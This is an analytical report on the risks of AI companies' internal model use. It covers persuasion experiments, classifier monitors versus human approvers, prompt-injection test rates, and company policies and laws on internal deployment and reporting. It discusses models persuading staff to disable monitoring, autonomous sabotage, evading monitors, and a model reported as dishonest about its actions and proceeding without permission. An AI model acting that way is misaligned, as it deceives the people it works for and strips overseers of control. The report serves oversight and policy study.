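| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

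The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

The models seem to have been more persuasive because they supplied more information. They wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

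In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average donation was 6.6 pence higher among participants who talked to a canvasser from a fundraising firm and 21.3 pence higher among those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6.

The AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

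These experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could persuade its developer's staff to grant it something it should not have. The participants were talking to a stranger about public policy. An engineer knows that the agent is a model, has seen it make mistakes and can often check its claims against a log. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also much easier than switching off a monitoring system, which could get someone fired. On the other hand, staff may trust a model more because it has been right so often. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to persuaders whom people already know and trust, which leaves open whether familiarity would make a model more or less persuasive.

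The fading may not matter much at work, because an employee only has to stay convinced until they approve the action. The finding about length is probably more useful, since it suggests that approvers should be wary of a long, fluent case for an exception. A company could make agents request permission in a few short statements that the approver can check, though these experiments didn't test that.

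### Handing the checking to another model

A company might have software check an agent's commands if people overlook dangerous ones and can be persuaded to approve them. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that it allowed. At the experiment's rates, about 8.6 of the ten harmful actions that the invented company's agents attempt each year would get past people like the testers, compared with about 1.1 for the classifier.

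Anthropic also gives the classifier some protection against persuasion by removing the agent's explanations from the classifier's input. A human supervisor usually reads those explanations and may have little else to judge the agent's actions by.

But the classifier missed 11% of the obvious dangers in the experiment and 17% of the real overeager actions in the earlier test. Apollo Research also wrote artificial attacks to find its weaknesses. The classifier's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Because the attacks were deliberately difficult, these rates don't measure how much it misses in ordinary use.

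Another result that seems to favour the classifier has more to do with the agents' own resistance to prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent.

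Having a person review the commands that the classifier allows may help less than hoped, because the commands it misses also seem to be harder for people to recognise. In the main experiment, people refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 it allowed (about 5%), though these numbers are small.

A user who relies on a classifier depends on another model, often from the same company as the agent. The user can no longer tell from experience how well the checking works, because most of it happens out of sight. A single weakness in the classifier would affect every session it checks, whereas one careless engineer affects only their own sessions. The company therefore has to keep testing the classifier and recording its failures, and that work depends more on the staff who run the classifier than on the honesty of the agents' users.

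A classifier can also reduce the number of requests that people have to review and increase the share that deserve attention, which is closer to the conditions in Yan's experiment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems, but its own experiment suggests that an ordinary approval prompt is a poor way to do this. Reviewers would do better if they had time to examine the change and were told plainly what it would affect, preferably by a source other than the agent proposing it.

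## What company policies and laws ask about internal use

Some rules for internal use depend on who is using a model, and others on what the model might do. The first kind, such as a rule that relaxes safeguards for vetted staff, follows the trusted-user argument. The second kind includes rules that bar staff from using a model until it has passed certain tests. Since 2024, the policies of the largest AI companies have moved towards testing and monitoring the model, and the first laws to mention internal use take the same approach.

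### Lighter rules for trusted users

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. According to its change log, Anthropic decided in October 2024 that its stricter safeguards could vary with the user. A system open to the public still had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to break its safeguards. For "internal use, safety testing and deployments to sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic required access controls and monitoring instead.

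On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) gives safety testing as an example of work that may need different safeguards. The company planned to vet outside partners' trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and called this a "compensating control" for the protections it adjusted. This vetting addresses only misuse, although monitoring might also catch harm that a partner did not ask for.

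In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. But in the same note, Anthropic accepted that the main danger from models able to do AI research was "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". Such sabotage generally does not depend on anyone stealing the model, so having few employees who could steal one does not reduce that danger.

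Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model posed a high risk, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. That may be the safest way to handle a model that could help a terrorist, but it is less clearly the safest for a model that might misbehave unprompted, because researchers' accounts can reach systems that customers' accounts cannot.

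OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, bases its safeguards on what a model can do. If a model reaches the "High" level of capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. Only the "Critical" level requires this during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans", so a High-level model can have weaker safeguards while it is still in development. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities, and it planned to revise the framework.

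### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for misaligned models that does not depend on who the users are. A model reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, it has a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and hide what it is doing, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside major AI companies, because they could influence how the company trains their successors and what evidence the company has about the successors' safety.

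At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not carry out such sabotage. The developer could show that the models lack the ability or inclination, that it monitors or restricts their internal use, or that code review and divided access leave them few opportunities. Anthropic does not list background checks on staff as a way to make this argument.

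This is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It does commit to publishing reports on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February 2026 rewrite made flexibility the policy's basic principle and broke promises that people had relied on.

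A higher threshold covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. At this level, Anthropic does not accept the argument that trusted users limit the risk, even for misuse. It recommends that developers also show that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and should account for internal tools that are less restricted than the public product.

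Anthropic's plans for this threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This is the wider meaning of "insider" that Apollo Research wants governments to use.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, plus any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. It must always include internal models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model is much riskier in these ways than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so employees may already have been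 using the model for some time before the public learns about it.

### OpenAI's new reviews

OpenAI made larger changes after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal because AI models are harder to analyse with the rigour those industries expect.

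卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

1. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case, which covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders from research and safety, along with the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
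4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.

This process would work even if nobody was dishonest or caught. A loyal team can be too optimistic about its own work, and the dissenting report is a check on that. The automatic pause would help when people are slow to respond, as reviewers allegedly were during the September training run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. They mainly concern training but also require tamper-proof records of what agents do when staff use them.

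OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research in a sandbox, internal deployment for employees' practical work, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

IT之家 reports that during internal deployment, employees can give a model more access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that the risk rises at this point and requires a review because the model gains access. The trusted-user argument would instead treat internal deployment as the safe step, since the users are vetted staff.

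The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows what such a review might look for. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the public release, but both faults would matter just as much to an employee as to a customer.

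Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on what a model can do. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework's rule that company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the safety reviews it carried out before external launches to also cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

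### California, New York and the European Union

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that there appeared to be no governance of internal deployment. They examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a company could argue that the word covered only public or commercial release, and it was unclear which reading a court would accept.

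California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice now address internal use directly. The first two are laws. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three require developers to plan how they will manage risks from internal use, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk.

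| Rules | Who sees the results | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public sees the developer's framework, and the state's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State regulators, with a published framework | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

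SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law therefore applies to dangers that may come from the model itself, whoever is using it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* for its wider approach. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models. They also apply "in some cases" to internal models, for risks from circumventing oversight. Read literally, this leaves out an employee who misuses an internal model if the model itself does not circumvent oversight.

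OpenAI discusses such employees elsewhere in the same document, under "insider threats". That section covers both people and models, but with different controls for each. It lists screening and training for staff, monitoring for unusual activity, and sandboxes for models.

These legal duties concern very large harms. OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have done damage on that scale, and an agent that deletes a colleague's checkpoints would not. A company could therefore meet its duties on catastrophic risk while its agents regularly did smaller harms that no user wanted. Regulators have some reason to concentrate on the worst cases, but smaller incidents may be the best warning that a catastrophic one is possible.

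### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "very low". The company raised the rating to "low" in August because of uncertainty after the break-ins, and kept it there for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The change therefore reflects Anthropic's confidence in its own arguments more than any measured increase in danger.

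The ratings rest on evidence about the models' abilities, their behaviour in tests, and how well the company would detect sabotage. The break-ins showed that such evidence can miss serious faults. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

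The ratings "low" and "very low" are also hard to check. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not give a probability for either, so two people could agree on the evidence and still choose different ratings. It would be more useful to know which findings would make Anthropic change its rating again.

Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the higher threshold for automated research and its public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

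Outsiders have checked more than this minimum, as in the review of the August report for METR. But those reviewers relied on what Anthropic had written, so they were better able to judge the company's reasoning than to tell whether it had missed something.

OpenAI's governance framework uses tiers of capability instead. A model is in the second of three tiers for loss of control if it can do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. For example, it could insert flaws into software that are subtle enough to survive expert review. OpenAI considers most of these tiers exploratory. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule that out. The tiers describe what a model could do, not how likely it is to do it, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's ratings.

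Outsiders are starting to examine that likelihood at OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months on Apollo's part, testing several claims, including that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Apollo can use records of what agents did for real employees, which an experiment with a fictional company cannot provide.

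### Delay, secrecy and outside reporting

One objection to regulating internal use is that it could slow down safety work. A company learns about a new model partly by letting staff use it. If no one could use the model until the company had completed a report, the safety team could not run the tests the report needs. Delay also puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors do not face the same rules.

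The existing rules largely avoid the first problem because they require developers to plan and report, but not to get a regulator's permission before staff use a model. A stricter rule could also avoid it by treating testing separately from ordinary work. Under OpenAI's stages, for example, researchers can study a model in a sandbox before the review that decides whether other employees may use it. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases but give it more confidence in moving forward.

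The concern about secrets is harder to answer. A useful report has to describe what an unreleased model can do, how the company monitors it and where the monitoring is weak. Competitors would like to know about the model's abilities, and attackers would like to know about the monitoring. Anthropic allows itself to remove material from public reports to protect intellectual property, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it must disclose that it has done so. In July 2026 it also narrowed its promise of unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information that matters to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share more widely. A company that withholds a report from some of its own vetted staff has a fair case for withholding it from people outside the company.

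Supporters of outside reporting mostly ask for less than full publication. Stix and colleagues propose sharing critical information with selected recipients, such as cleared staff and government agencies. They cite rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, where they found both targeted disclosure and limits on internal access. They suggest that governments could offer AI companies better security and access to energy in return.

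Maheshwari and colleagues would generally require reports only on a company's most capable or riskiest internal model, to limit the work of reporting. They would also have companies send most of the information about insider threats to regulators in confidence. They argue that regular reporting may be one of the few ways to find and manage the risks before they cause harm, because outsiders can see so little of how companies use their best models.

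Confidential reporting largely resolves the objection about secrets, but it works only if companies report fully and the regulator can tell when they don't. Companies still decide which models are risky enough to report and what evidence to include. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the times it lost control of agents in testing. The allegation is unproven, but it shows why a regulator might want to see the logs as well as the company's summary.

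Embedded assessors could do some of that checking without making the logs public. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

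Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI agreed to the assessments voluntarily. A regulator with the legal power to inspect the same records could do so without the company's consent, but it would need experts who could understand them.
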